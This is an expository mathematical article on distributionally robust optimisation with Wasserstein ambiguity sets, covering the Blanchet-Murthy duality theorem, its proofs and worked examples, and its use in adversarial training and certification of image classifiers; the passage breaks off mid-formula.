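# Distributionally robust optimisation with optimal transport: bounding model risk, and training and certifying robust classifiers

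## What it means to be robust to a change of distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of choosing a model's parameters, or making any other decision, so that the average loss stays low under every probability distribution in a chosen set, called the *ambiguity set*. Ordinary methods use only a single assumed or estimated distribution. Researchers have built ambiguity sets in several ways since the 1950s. One way is to start from a baseline distribution and include every distribution that can be reached from it by moving probability at a limited total transport cost. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) showed how to compute the worst average loss over such a set. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) used that result to train neural networks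 that resist deliberate tampering with their inputs.

### Loss, expected loss and training

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, say the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of labels. Its behaviour depends on parameters θ, which in a neural network are the numerical weights. Write z = (x, y) for an input together with its correct label. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the classifier does on that example. The usual choice for neural networks is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. If examples Z follow a distribution P, the *expected loss*, or risk, is the average

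E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

In practice nobody knows P. The modeller has n examples, and *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the θ with the smallest average loss over them. This replaces P with the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each observed example.

ERM works very well when future data resemble the sample, but parameters tuned to a finite sample also fit its chance features. They therefore often perform disappointingly on a second dataset, even one from the same distribution. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) discusses this effect as the "optimizer's curse" and compares it to overfitting. Worse, the new data may follow a different distribution, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or somebody has altered the inputs on purpose.

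### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Neural networks turned out to be easy to fool by altering their inputs on purpose. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could switch a network's prediction, and named the altered images *adversarial examples*. In the illustration used by *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. The 2013 paper also found that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different examples, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

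Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs little more than multiplication. Take a linear score with n inputs, whose weights have average size m. Shift each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. No input has changed by more than ε, yet the score has risen by εmn, and with hundreds or thousands of pixels that is a lot. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient method* computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

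x → x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; (x, y))).

*Adversarial training* turns the attack into a training procedure. At each step one takes an example, perturbs the input so as to raise the loss, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits; after adversarial training the figure was 17.9%. They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still failed on 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacks, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise mostly cancels out, so preparing for typical disturbances did almost nothing against the worst one. (The 17.9% is itself a modest claim, since it concerns the same one-step attack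 that the training used.)

A stronger attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It takes many small gradient steps where the fast gradient method takes a single large one, and after each step it moves the point back into the permitted region around the original input if the step has left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that all these procedures aim, more or less accurately, at one problem:

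minimise over θ: E_P[ max over permitted δ of ℓ(θ; (x + δ, y)) ].

A perturbation δ is usually permitted if it changes no pixel by more than ε. An adversary that can move every input by at most a fixed distance is a *pointwise adversary*. A small inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted perturbation can do much damage, but the maximum is hard to compute. PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD seldom misses much, though they conceded that isolated and much worse points could still exist. Low loss under PGD therefore shows that one good attack failed, but does not bound the loss that a better attack could cause.

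### The distributionally robust problem

In DRO the adversary chooses a distribution, where a pointwise adversary chooses a perturbation for each input. Given an ambiguity set 𝒫, the problem is

minimise over θ: sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists. For fixed θ, the value of the inner problem is the largest expected loss that any distribution in 𝒫 can produce. This quantity, the *distributional model risk*, is of interest even when there is nothing to train. For example, Blanchet and Murthy consider an insurer who computes the probability of ruin from a simplified model and wants to know how high the true probability could be if the model is somewhat wrong. The inner problem is the hard part because the unknown is an entire probability distribution, which generally takes infinitely many variables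 to describe. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call it "nature's subproblem" in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field.

If 𝒫 contains only the empirical distribution, DRO reduces to ERM. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the possible inputs, the worst of them puts all its probability on the most damaging point, and the frequencies in the data no longer matter. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that a ball in Wasserstein distance (defined below) gives the first case at radius zero and the second once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible points. The useful cases lie between these extremes, where the kind of set matters at least as much as its size.

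### Reweighting the data or moving it

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want an ambiguity set to be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, yet small enough to leave out pathological distributions that would make the decision needlessly cautious. Many authors have used balls defined by an *f-divergence*. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence of P from a baseline distribution P₀ is

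D_f(P‖P₀) = E_P₀[ f(dP/dP₀) ],

where dP/dP₀ is the ratio between the probabilities that P and P₀ give to the same point. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence.

Let P₀ be the empirical distribution of n images. Under either of these two divergences, a distribution that puts any probability on an image outside the sample is infinitely far from P₀. The ball therefore contains only reweightings of the n images. This set is sensible if the worry is that a rare group of patients will be more common next year than in the data. It is useless against tampering, because an adversary confined to the ball can make the digit seven more frequent but cannot alter its pixels. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give the same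 reason for using transport costs in adversarial training. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn draw the stronger conclusion that, if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the empirical distribution contains it with probability zero, however large the radius.

Some f-divergences do let probability leave the sample. Kuhn and colleagues note that total variation balls allow this unless one adds an explicit restriction, and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, make the same point about Burg entropy, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its arguments swapped. But with Burg entropy, the amount of probability that may leave depends only on the radius, not on where it goes. Moving probability to an image one grey level away from a training image adds as much divergence as moving the same amount to pure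 static, because the divergence does not depend on how near two points are.

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the effect of this omission with three pictures, each summarised by its histogram over 256 grey levels. The first is the true picture, the second is a low-contrast version of it, which is all the observer has, and the third is so dark that its details are hard to make out. Measured from the observed histogram, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true picture and only 2.33 for the dark one, so any divergence ball around the observed histogram that includes the true histogram also includes the dark one. Wasserstein distance gives the sensible order, with the true picture at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0.

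### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

Think of two distributions P and Q as two piles of sand of equal total weight, an image that Kuhn and colleagues also use. A *coupling* of P and Q, or transport plan, specifies how much sand goes from each place in Q to each place in P. Formally it is a joint distribution for a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z on its own follows P and Z′ on its own follows Q. A *transport cost* c(z, z₀) sets the price of moving one unit of probability from z₀ to z. It is never negative, it is zero for staying put, and it satisfies a mild continuity condition (lower semicontinuity) which ensures that a cheapest plan exists. The *optimal transport cost* is the price of that plan:

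W_c(P, Q) = inf over couplings of E[c(Z, Z′)].

We can work out a small case by hand. Let Q have half its probability at 0 and half at 3 on a line, and let P have half at 1 and half at 5. There are two obvious transport plans between Q and P.

| Plan | Average distance moved | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 and 3 → 5 | ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5 | ½·1 + ½·4 = 2.5 |
| 0 → 5 and 3 → 1 | ½·5 + ½·2 = 3.5 | ½·25 + ½·4 = 14.5 |

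Every other plan mixes these two. If an amount a of the probability at 0 goes to 5 and the rest of it goes to 1, the average distance is 1.5 + 4a and the average squared distance is 2.5 + 24a. Both are smallest at a = 0, so W_c(P, Q) is 1.5 when the cost is distance and 2.5 when it is squared distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and Q is infinite because they share no points. It would still be infinite if P's points were 0.001 and 3.001, even though the smallest average distance would then be only 0.001.

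The *p-Wasserstein distance* is the p-th root of W_c when c is the p-th power of an ordinary distance. In the example, the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1.5 and the 2-Wasserstein distance is √2.5, about 1.58. Sinha and colleagues call W_c a Wasserstein distance for any cost c, while Blanchet and Murthy keep the broader term and point out that W_c is a metric if c is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Squared distance violates the triangle inequality, because going from 0 to 2 costs 4 in one move but only 2 with a stop at 1.

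From here on, the ambiguity set is the set of all P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the *budget*. A p-Wasserstein ball of radius r is the same set with ρ = r^p. The set contains distributions on points that nobody has observed, as long as the average cost of moving P₀ to them is at most ρ. Because the budget limits only the average, an adversary can move some points further by moving others less. Suppose the baseline is Q from the example, the cost is squared distance and ρ = 1. The adversary can then move both halves by 1, or leave one half alone and move the other by √2. An adversary whose budget is shared across points in this way is a *distributional adversary*. A pointwise adversary fits the same formula with a different cost. For PGD, Birrell and Shen set this cost to zero for any move of length at most δ and to infinity for any longer move. Both versions normally assign infinite cost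 to changing the label, so the adversary can alter the image but not the correct answer.

Here W_c compares whole distributions of data. Each image is a single point z, and the distance between two images enters through c. Some work on adversarial attacks instead uses the Wasserstein distance to compare two individual images. It treats the brightness of each pixel as mass, so an attack is small if it moves a little brightness a short distance.

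### Where the idea came from

Kuhn and colleagues trace distributional robustness to Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a vendor should stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses a set of possible parameter values and no probabilities. The approach was long neglected before it revived in the late 1990s. Most early DRO followed Scarf and fixed a few moments of the distribution. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set includes implausible distributions that plentiful data would rule out. In Scarf's problem the worst-case demand takes only two values, and Gao and Kleywegt cite later work in which the resulting decision does poorly under more likely conditions. Ben-Tal and co-authors responded in 2013 by using f-divergence balls around a reference distribution. The modeller can shrink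 the radius of the ball as data accumulate.

Pflug and Wozabal introduced transport-based sets in 2007 for choosing investment portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. Wozabal (2008), in *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity*, reduced more general versions to finite-dimensional but non-convex problems, for which the available algorithms were slow and could miss the best solution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn removed much of this obstacle in 2015 by proving that if the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions of the data, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around a sample equals the value of a finite convex programme, sometimes a linear one. In 2016, Blanchet and Murthy, and independently Gao and Kleywegt a few days later, published duality results that cover far more general losses and allow baselines other than a sample. Blanchet and Murthy needed that generality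 because an insurer may replace a jagged reserve process with Brownian motion, which is easier to analyse, and no Kullback-Leibler ball around Brownian motion contains the original process. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still treats moment, f-divergence and Wasserstein sets as standard choices.

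## The duality theorem of Blanchet and Murthy

The theorem of Blanchet and Murthy replaces the search for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set by the minimisation of a function of one variable. The parameters θ stay fixed in this section, so ℓ(z) stands for ℓ(θ; z). For a budget ρ > 0, the problem is to compute the distributional model risk

sup { E_P[ℓ(Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }.

(Blanchet and Murthy write μ, f, δ and λ for P₀, ℓ, ρ and the penalty γ, and they put the starting point first in the cost.)

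A small rewriting makes the problem look much more familiar. A distribution P belongs to the ambiguity set exactly when some transport plan from P₀ to P costs at most ρ, so the adversary may as well choose the plan directly. Let π be a joint distribution for a pair (Z, Z₀), where Z₀ is the starting point and Z the destination. The problem becomes

sup { E_π[ℓ(Z)] : Z₀ follows P₀ under π, and E_π[c(Z, Z₀)] ≤ ρ }.

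The objective and the constraints are now linear in π, so this is a linear programme with infinitely many variables. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem whose value bounds the value of the first.

### What the theorem assumes

The points z belong to a *Polish space*, a space whose topology comes from a metric that is complete (sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converge) and separable (some countable set has points arbitrarily close to every point). Ordinary d-dimensional space is Polish, and so is the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The *Skorokhod space*, which consists of paths over a time interval with jumps allowed, is also Polish under a suitable metric. Blanchet and Murthy need this space for their insurance application because ruin depends on the whole history of the insurer's reserves, which drop suddenly at each claim. The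 proof uses two facts about Polish spaces: for any probability distribution on one, a compact set can contain all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability, and certain awkward sets that arise from taking suprema still have well-defined probabilities.

The transport cost is finite, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, and it is zero exactly when the two points coincide. Lower semicontinuity means that the cost may drop at the limit of a sequence of moves but may not jump up. Without it, a sequence of transport plans could satisfy the cost constraint while their limit violated it. P₀ always belongs to the ambiguity set because leaving every point in place has zero cost. Moving between different points must have a positive cost, but later versions of the theorem drop this requirement.

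The loss must be upper semicontinuous, which means it may jump up at the limit of a sequence of points but may not drop. Any continuous loss qualifies, including the cross-entropy of a neural network with continuous activations. A loss equal to 1 on a closed set of failures and 0 elsewhere also qualifies, so the theorem covers the worst-case probability of an event. If the set of failures were open, a sequence of failures could converge to a point that is not a failure, and the limit of increasingly damaging plans could be harmless. The loss ℓ must also be integrable under P₀, so that the baseline loss is finite and expressions of the form ∞ − ∞ do not arise in the dual problem.

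### Weak duality

Take any number γ ≥ 0 and any function φ of the starting point (measurable, so that its average exists) such that

φ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀) ≥ ℓ(z) for all z and z₀.

One can think of γ as a charge per unit of transport cost. Then φ(z₀) is a cap on the loss, net of charges, that the adversary can get out of a unit of probability that starts at z₀. For every plan π within the budget,

γρ + E_P₀[φ(Z₀)]

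= γρ + E_π[φ(Z₀)]

≥ γρ + E_π[ℓ(Z) − γ c(Z, Z₀)]

= E_π[ℓ(Z)] + γ(ρ − E_π[c(Z, Z₀)])

≥ E_π[ℓ(Z)].

The first equality holds because Z₀ follows P₀ under π. The inequality after it follows from averaging the condition on φ over π. The next step rearranges terms, and the last drops γ times the unused budget, which cannot be negative.

The top line does not depend on π, so it bounds the loss under every affordable plan at once. For a given γ, the smallest φ that satisfies the condition is the *robust surrogate*

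φ_γ(z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀) },

and therefore

sup { E_P[ℓ(Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z₀)] for every γ ≥ 0.

This inequality is *weak duality*. The argument barely uses the topological assumptions, and the inequality holds for every γ. A poor choice of γ loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, so the bound still gives a guarantee for a trained model when we cannot be sure of having found the best γ.

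### Strong duality and the reduction to one variable

Blanchet and Murthy prove that the best of these bounds is exact. Under the assumptions above,

sup { E_P[ℓ(Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z₀)] },

and some value γ* attains the infimum.

On the left, the unknown is a probability distribution on the whole space. On the right, the unknown is one nonnegative number, and the only distribution that appears is P₀, which the modeller chose and can usually sample from. If P₀ is the empirical distribution of examples z₁, …, zₙ, the right-hand side is

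inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(zᵢ) }.

Each φ_γ(zᵢ) comes from a search over single points z, and the n searches interact only through γ. The outer minimisation is easy because each φ_γ(zᵢ) is a supremum of functions that are linear in γ. The whole expression is therefore convex in γ, and every local minimum is global. Since the adversary can always leave zᵢ where it is, φ_γ(zᵢ) is at least ℓ(zᵢ), so the expression is at least γρ plus the baseline loss. Hence γ* is at most the gap between worst-case and baseline loss, divided by ρ. For a loss between 0 and B, this is at most B/ρ.

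Blanchet and Murthy write that the reformulation makes the infinite-dimensional problem easy to solve, which is true for their ruin probabilities because the inner supremum has a formula. In general, φ_γ can be hard to compute. For a neural network, it requires maximising the loss minus a penalty, which can be about as hard as finding the worst adversarial example. Sinha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing a large γ, but they then can't choose ρ.

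### What the worst case looks like

Suppose a plan π* within the budget and a value γ* attain their respective optima. Both inequalities in the derivation of weak duality must then hold with equality. This gives two conditions:

ℓ(Z) − γ* c(Z, Z₀) = φ_γ*(Z₀) with probability one under π*, and

γ* (ρ − E_π*[c(Z, Z₀)]) = 0.

Conversely, any plan with transport cost at most ρ and any γ* that together satisfy both conditions are optimal. The condition on ℓ means that the worst-case plan sends each starting point to a point where the loss minus γ* times the transport cost is as large as possible. The condition on the budget means that the plan's total transport cost equals ρ unless γ* is zero.

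The two-point distribution from the previous section shows the conditions at work. The baseline P₀ has half its probability at 0 and half at 3, the cost is squared distance, and the loss is ℓ(z) = max(0, z − 2), so only points beyond 2 do any harm. The baseline loss is 0.5. A unit of probability at 3 is already on the slope. Its best move under penalty γ has length 1/(2γ), which gives φ_γ(3) = 1 + 1/(4γ). A unit at 0 must cross the flat stretch before it gains anything. It should stay where it is if γ > 1/8 and jump a distance 1/(2γ) if γ < 1/8, so φ_γ(0) = max(0, 1/(4γ) − 2). With ρ = 1 the dual problem is to minimise

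γ + ½(1 + 1/(4γ)) + ½ max(0, 1/(4γ) − 2).

The minimum is at γ* = 1/√8, about 0.354, where the value is about 1.21. The corresponding plan leaves the probability at 0 in place and moves the probability at 3 by √2. Its transport cost is ½ · 2 = 1, which equals the budget, and its expected loss is ½(1 + √2), again about 1.21. Moving both halves by 1 has the same transport cost but gives an expected loss of 1.

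| Budget ρ | γ* | Probability at 0 | Probability at 3 | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | stays | moves to 4.41 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 0.125 | stays | moves to 7 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 0.125 | half stays, half moves to 4 | moves to 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.125 | moves to 4 | moves to 7 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 0.1 | moves to 5 | moves to 8 | 4.5 |

In the row for ρ = 12, γ* = 1/8, and staying at 0 and jumping to 4 are equally good for the adversary. The limit ρ allows only half of the probability at 0 to make the jump. A worst-case plan may therefore have to split a point between several destinations. In a dataset, this means the worst distribution may contain both the original and the altered form of an example, each with a fraction of the weight.

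The table also shows that γ* is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget. Between ρ = 8 and ρ = 16 the loss rises by 1, which is the budget increase of 8 times the rate of 1/8. The worst-case loss is a concave function of ρ, so each additional unit of budget raises the loss by no more than the one before.

### Zero penalty, ties and near-optimal plans

If γ* = 0, the dual does not penalise transport, so the surrogate φ₀(z₀) equals sup ℓ for every starting point z₀, and so does the worst-case value. A worst-case plan, if one exists, puts all its probability on points that maximise ℓ and may leave part of the budget unused. If ℓ has no upper bound and the worst-case value is finite, γ* cannot be zero, because φ₀ would be infinite. This is why the adversary in the table always uses the whole budget.

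When almost every starting point has a single best destination T(z₀), the first optimality condition forces Z = T(Z₀), and the worst-case plan is unique. This condition is not necessary for uniqueness, because in the row for ρ = 12 the budget determines how the tie at 0 is broken. In the 2017 preprint of their paper, Blanchet and Murthy remark that a concave loss and a cost convex in z guarantee a single best destination, given some growth conditions. These assumptions are too weak, because either the loss must be strictly concave or the cost strictly convex in z. For example, suppose all the baseline probability is at 0 on the real line, ℓ(z) = z, and the cost is the distance for moves up to length 1 and the squared distance for longer moves. With ρ = ½, every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean ½ attains the worst-case value of ½.

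In practice a plan is seldom exactly optimal. For any affordable plan π, the amount by which its loss falls short of the worst case equals

E_π[φ_γ*(Z₀) − ℓ(Z) + γ* c(Z, Z₀)] + γ*(ρ − E_π[c(Z, Z₀)]).

Both terms are nonnegative. The first measures how far the chosen destinations fall short of the best ones, and the second is γ* times the unused budget. If γ* > 0, a plan within ε of the worst case must therefore have a transport cost of at least ρ − ε/γ*.

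### When no worst case exists, and when the bound is infinite

The theorem gives the value of a supremum, but there may be no distribution that attains it. Blanchet and Murthy give an example on the real line where the baseline distribution puts all its probability at 0, the loss is max(0, 1 − e^(−z)) and the cost is |z − z₀|/(1 + |z − z₀|). This cost is a metric and is always below 1, so with a budget of 2 the adversary can move all the probability as far as it likes. The loss approaches 1 as z grows but never reaches it, so for every distribution there is another with a higher expected loss. The dual problem still gives the correct value of 1, at γ* = 0.

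A worst-case distribution exists whenever the space is compact, so one exists for images whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, if the loss is continuous. For unbounded spaces, Blanchet and Murthy give sufficient conditions for the case γ* > 0, which ensure that nothing is gained by moving probability off to infinity. They are that the space is locally compact in the topology of a norm, as d-dimensional space is, that the cost grows without limit as the distance grows, and that the increase in loss becomes negligible relative to the cost over long distances.

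If the loss grows faster than the cost, the worst-case expected loss is infinite. Suppose again that all the baseline probability is at 0, but now with the loss z² and the plain distance |z − z₀| as cost. The adversary moves a probability of ρ/M to the point M. This costs ρ/M · M = ρ, and the expected loss is ρ/M · M² = ρM, which grows without limit as M increases, for any budget ρ > 0. In the dual problem, φ_γ is infinite for every γ. Blanchet and Murthy show that, in general, the worst case is infinite if the ratio ℓ(z)/(1 + c(z, z₀)) is unbounded in z for a set of starting points z₀ with positive baseline probability. They suggest using this rule to guide the choice of cost. If the cost is squared distance, for example, the loss z² gives a finite bound whenever the baseline has finite variance, because φ_γ is finite for every γ above 1.

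### How the proof works

Blanchet and Murthy first prove the theorem for a compact space and a continuous cost function, using Fenchel duality, a general theorem about minimising the difference between a convex and a concave function. They minimise γρ + E_P₀[φ(Z₀)] over continuous functions g(z, z₀) that have the form φ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀), for some φ and some γ ≥ 0, and are at least ℓ(z) everywhere. Linear functionals on continuous functions over a compact space correspond to signed measures, so the Fenchel dual is a maximisation over measures. Because of the required form of g, the measure must have P₀ as the distribution of its starting points and a transport cost of at most ρ. Because g ≥ ℓ, it must also be nonnegative. The dual is therefore the original problem over transport plans, and Fenchel's theorem shows that the two problems have the same optimal value and that a worst-case plan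 exists.

To allow costs c that are only lower semicontinuous, Blanchet and Murthy use a sequence of continuous costs that increases to c. Each of these costs has a worst-case plan, and on a compact space some subsequence of the plans converges. The limiting plan stays within the budget for c because the approximating costs are continuous and increase to c. Because ℓ is upper semicontinuous, the expected loss under the limiting plan is at least the limit of the expected losses along the subsequence.

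The proof needs a new idea when the space is not compact. Kantorovich duality, the classical theorem on optimal transport, concerns the minimum-cost plan between two given distributions. Because both distributions are fixed, the plans are *tight*: for any ε > 0, one compact set carries at least 1 − ε of the probability under every plan. A tight family always has convergent subsequences, so limiting arguments work. Here only the starting distribution P₀ is fixed, so tightness can fail. It still holds on the real line with distance as cost, since at most a fraction ρ/M of the probability can travel further than M. It fails if the cost is bounded, as in the example without a worst case. It also fails in spaces of paths, where the adversary can move all the probability a short distance in any of infinitely many directions, so no compact set contains all the destinations.

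Blanchet and Murthy therefore cover the space with compact sets chosen separately for each plan. They fix a plan π with finite cost and finite expected loss, and choose a growing sequence of compact sets Sₙ such that the part of π outside Sₙ × Sₙ has probability at most 1/n and transport cost at most ρ/n. Inside Sₙ they solve the problem exactly with a budget of ρ(1 − 1/n), then combine the solution with the part of π outside. The combined plan has transport cost at most ρ, so its expected loss cannot exceed the true worst case. Letting n grow shows that a dual bound with destinations restricted to the points that π uses is no larger than the true worst case. A minimax theorem lets them exchange the order of choosing π and γ, and a final lemma shows that varying π removes the restriction on destinations.

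Since φ_γ is a supremum over uncountably many points, it need not be Borel measurable, in which case its average would have no obvious meaning. However, the set where φ_γ exceeds a given level is a projection of a Borel set, and on a Polish space such projections are measurable once we extend P₀ to the sets that differ from Borel sets only by events of probability zero.

### A shorter proof with weaker assumptions

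*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves a more general theorem in about a page. The proof uses the worst-case loss as a function of the budget, L(ρ). This function is concave. If the adversary can reach P₁ with budget ρ₁ and P₂ with budget ρ₂, then it can reach an equal mixture of P₁ and P₂ with the average of the two budgets, and the mixture's expected loss is the average of the two expected losses. The same holds for unequal mixtures, with weighted averages.

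A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. The lowest such line with slope γ meets the vertical axis at height

sup over ρ′ ≥ 0 of { L(ρ′) − γρ′ } = sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(Z)] − γ W_c(P, P₀) },

which is known as a Legendre transform (up to signs). The right-hand side is the adversary's problem with a penalty instead of a budget. Taking the envelope of the lines means applying the transform a second time, and gives for every ρ > 0

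L(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + sup over π of E_π[ℓ(Z) − γ c(Z, Z₀)] },

where π ranges over all plans that start from P₀. So far neither the loss nor the cost has to satisfy any continuity condition, and the only duality involved is that of functions of one real variable.

It remains to replace the supremum over plans by E_P₀[φ_γ(Z₀)], which lets the adversary optimise separately at each starting point. Zhang and colleagues call this exchange the *interchangeability principle* and prove that the duality formula holds for all ρ > 0 if and only if the principle holds for all γ > 0. The exchange is almost immediate for an empirical baseline, because the adversary can pick a nearly best destination for each of the n examples, and no plan can do better than the best destinations. A continuous baseline requires uncountably many choices, which together must form a valid joint distribution. Zhang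 and colleagues show that this requirement reduces to two measurability conditions on projections and selections, which both hold on every Polish space.

They also compare the assumptions of the earlier proofs. The table below condenses their comparison.

| Theorem | Transport cost | Loss | Baseline | Space | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | norm | largest of finitely many concave functions | empirical | convex subset of d-dimensional space | conic duality for moment problems |
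| Gao and Kleywegt | power of a metric | any measurable function | any | Polish | construction of a nearly worst distribution |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous | upper semicontinuous | any | Polish | Fenchel duality and compact approximation |
| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable function | any measurable function | any | any on which interchangeability holds | Legendre transform |

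Standard software can solve the finite convex programme of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, whereas the more general theorems leave the user to compute the inner supremum. Gao and Kleywegt construct a nearly worst-case distribution explicitly from the first-order conditions of the dual problem, while the Legendre argument proves equality without constructing such a distribution. Blanchet and Murthy thought that the 2016 version of Gao and Kleywegt's proof tacitly relied on closed balls being compact, which would exclude the path spaces they cared about. But Zhang and colleagues, including Gao, treat Polish spaces as the setting of both theorems.

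The Legendre proof is useful for classifiers because the loss no longer has to be upper semicontinuous. With an empirical baseline, the duality formula holds for any measurable loss, including a 0–1 error whose set of failures is not closed. The budget must still be positive. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a baseline concentrated at 0 and a loss equal to 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With distance as cost, any positive budget lets the adversary move all the probability slightly away from 0, so L(ρ) = 1 for every ρ > 0. At ρ = 0, the dual formula still gives 1, but L(0) = 0.

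### Infinite costs and fixed labels

Sinha and colleagues keep the labels fixed with the cost

c((x, y), (x₀, y₀)) = c_x(x, x₀) if y = y₀, and ∞ otherwise,

where c_x is the cost of altering the input. They use the same device to confine an attack to a small region of an image, by making changes to any other pixel infinitely expensive. Strictly speaking, neither theorem on which they build covers such costs. The 2017 preprint of Blanchet and Murthy's paper assumes that c is finite everywhere, and Sinha and colleagues state their own version of the duality result for finite, continuous costs. They then say that their results extend to the label-preserving cost with minor modifications.

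Later theorems fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues allow costs with values in [0, ∞]. Ichiba and Shi (2026) prove a version for lower semicontinuous costs with values in [0, ∞] in *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport*. The label-preserving cost satisfies their condition whenever c_x is lower semicontinuous, because a convergent sequence of labels from a finite set is eventually constant.

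When costs can be infinite, the case γ = 0 requires a convention for 0 · ∞. If 0 · ∞ = 0, changing a label carries no penalty, and φ₀ is the largest loss over all inputs and all labels. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by setting 0 · ∞ = ∞, and Ichiba and Shi likewise forbid moves of infinite cost when the multiplier is zero. Suppose that half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and that the largest loss over all possible images is 3 for the label "cat" and 5 for the label "dog". With a very large budget, the adversary can turn every image into the worst one for its label, so the worst-case loss is 4. Blanchet and Murthy's rule for γ* = 0, which assumes finite costs, would give 5. The infimum over γ is 4 under either convention, because φ_γ approaches the correct surrogate as γ falls towards zero, but no γ attains it if 0 · ∞ = 0.

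The pointwise adversary's cost is infinite for long moves and zero for short ones, and both properties violate Blanchet and Murthy's conditions. Zhang and colleagues require only that the cost of not moving be zero, so their theorem applies. For every γ, φ_γ(z₀) is the largest loss within the permitted distance of z₀, so γ = 0 is optimal. The duality formula therefore reduces to the average of these largest losses, which is the objective of ordinary adversarial training.

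Ichiba and Shi's theorem also allows several costs, each with its own budget, provided that a single transport plan satisfies all the budgets. They use it to assess financial models, with separate budgets for different features of a price path. The dual problem then has one multiplier for each budget, and P₀ is still the only distribution in it.

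## The worst-case probability of an event, from insurance ruin to misclassification

The inner supremum in the dual problem can be hard to compute, but it has a simple formula when the loss is the indicator of an event. Let A be a closed set, such as the reserve histories in which an insurer goes bankrupt or the images that a classifier labels wrongly. The loss ℓ(z) is 1 if z is in A and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss under P is P(A). The distributional model risk is then the highest probability of A under any distribution within the budget.

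### The enlarged event

Write c_A(z₀) for the infimum of c(z, z₀) over all z in A. This is the cost of reaching A from z₀, and it is zero if z₀ already lies in A. An adversary who pays γ per unit of transport cost has two sensible options at z₀. It can leave the point alone, or it can move the point into A as cheaply as possible, for a net gain of 1 − γ c_A(z₀). Moving it anywhere else costs something and gains nothing. The robust surrogate is therefore

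φ_γ(z₀) = (1 − γ c_A(z₀))⁺,

where the superscript plus replaces negative values by zero, and the duality theorem gives

sup { P(A) : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[(1 − γ c_A(Z₀))⁺] }.

We can find the best γ by looking at slopes. As γ grows, the term for a point z₀ outside A falls at the rate c_A(z₀) until γ reaches 1/c_A(z₀), and after that it stays at zero. To add these rates up, define

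h(u) = E_P₀[ c_A(Z₀) ; c_A(Z₀) ≤ u ],

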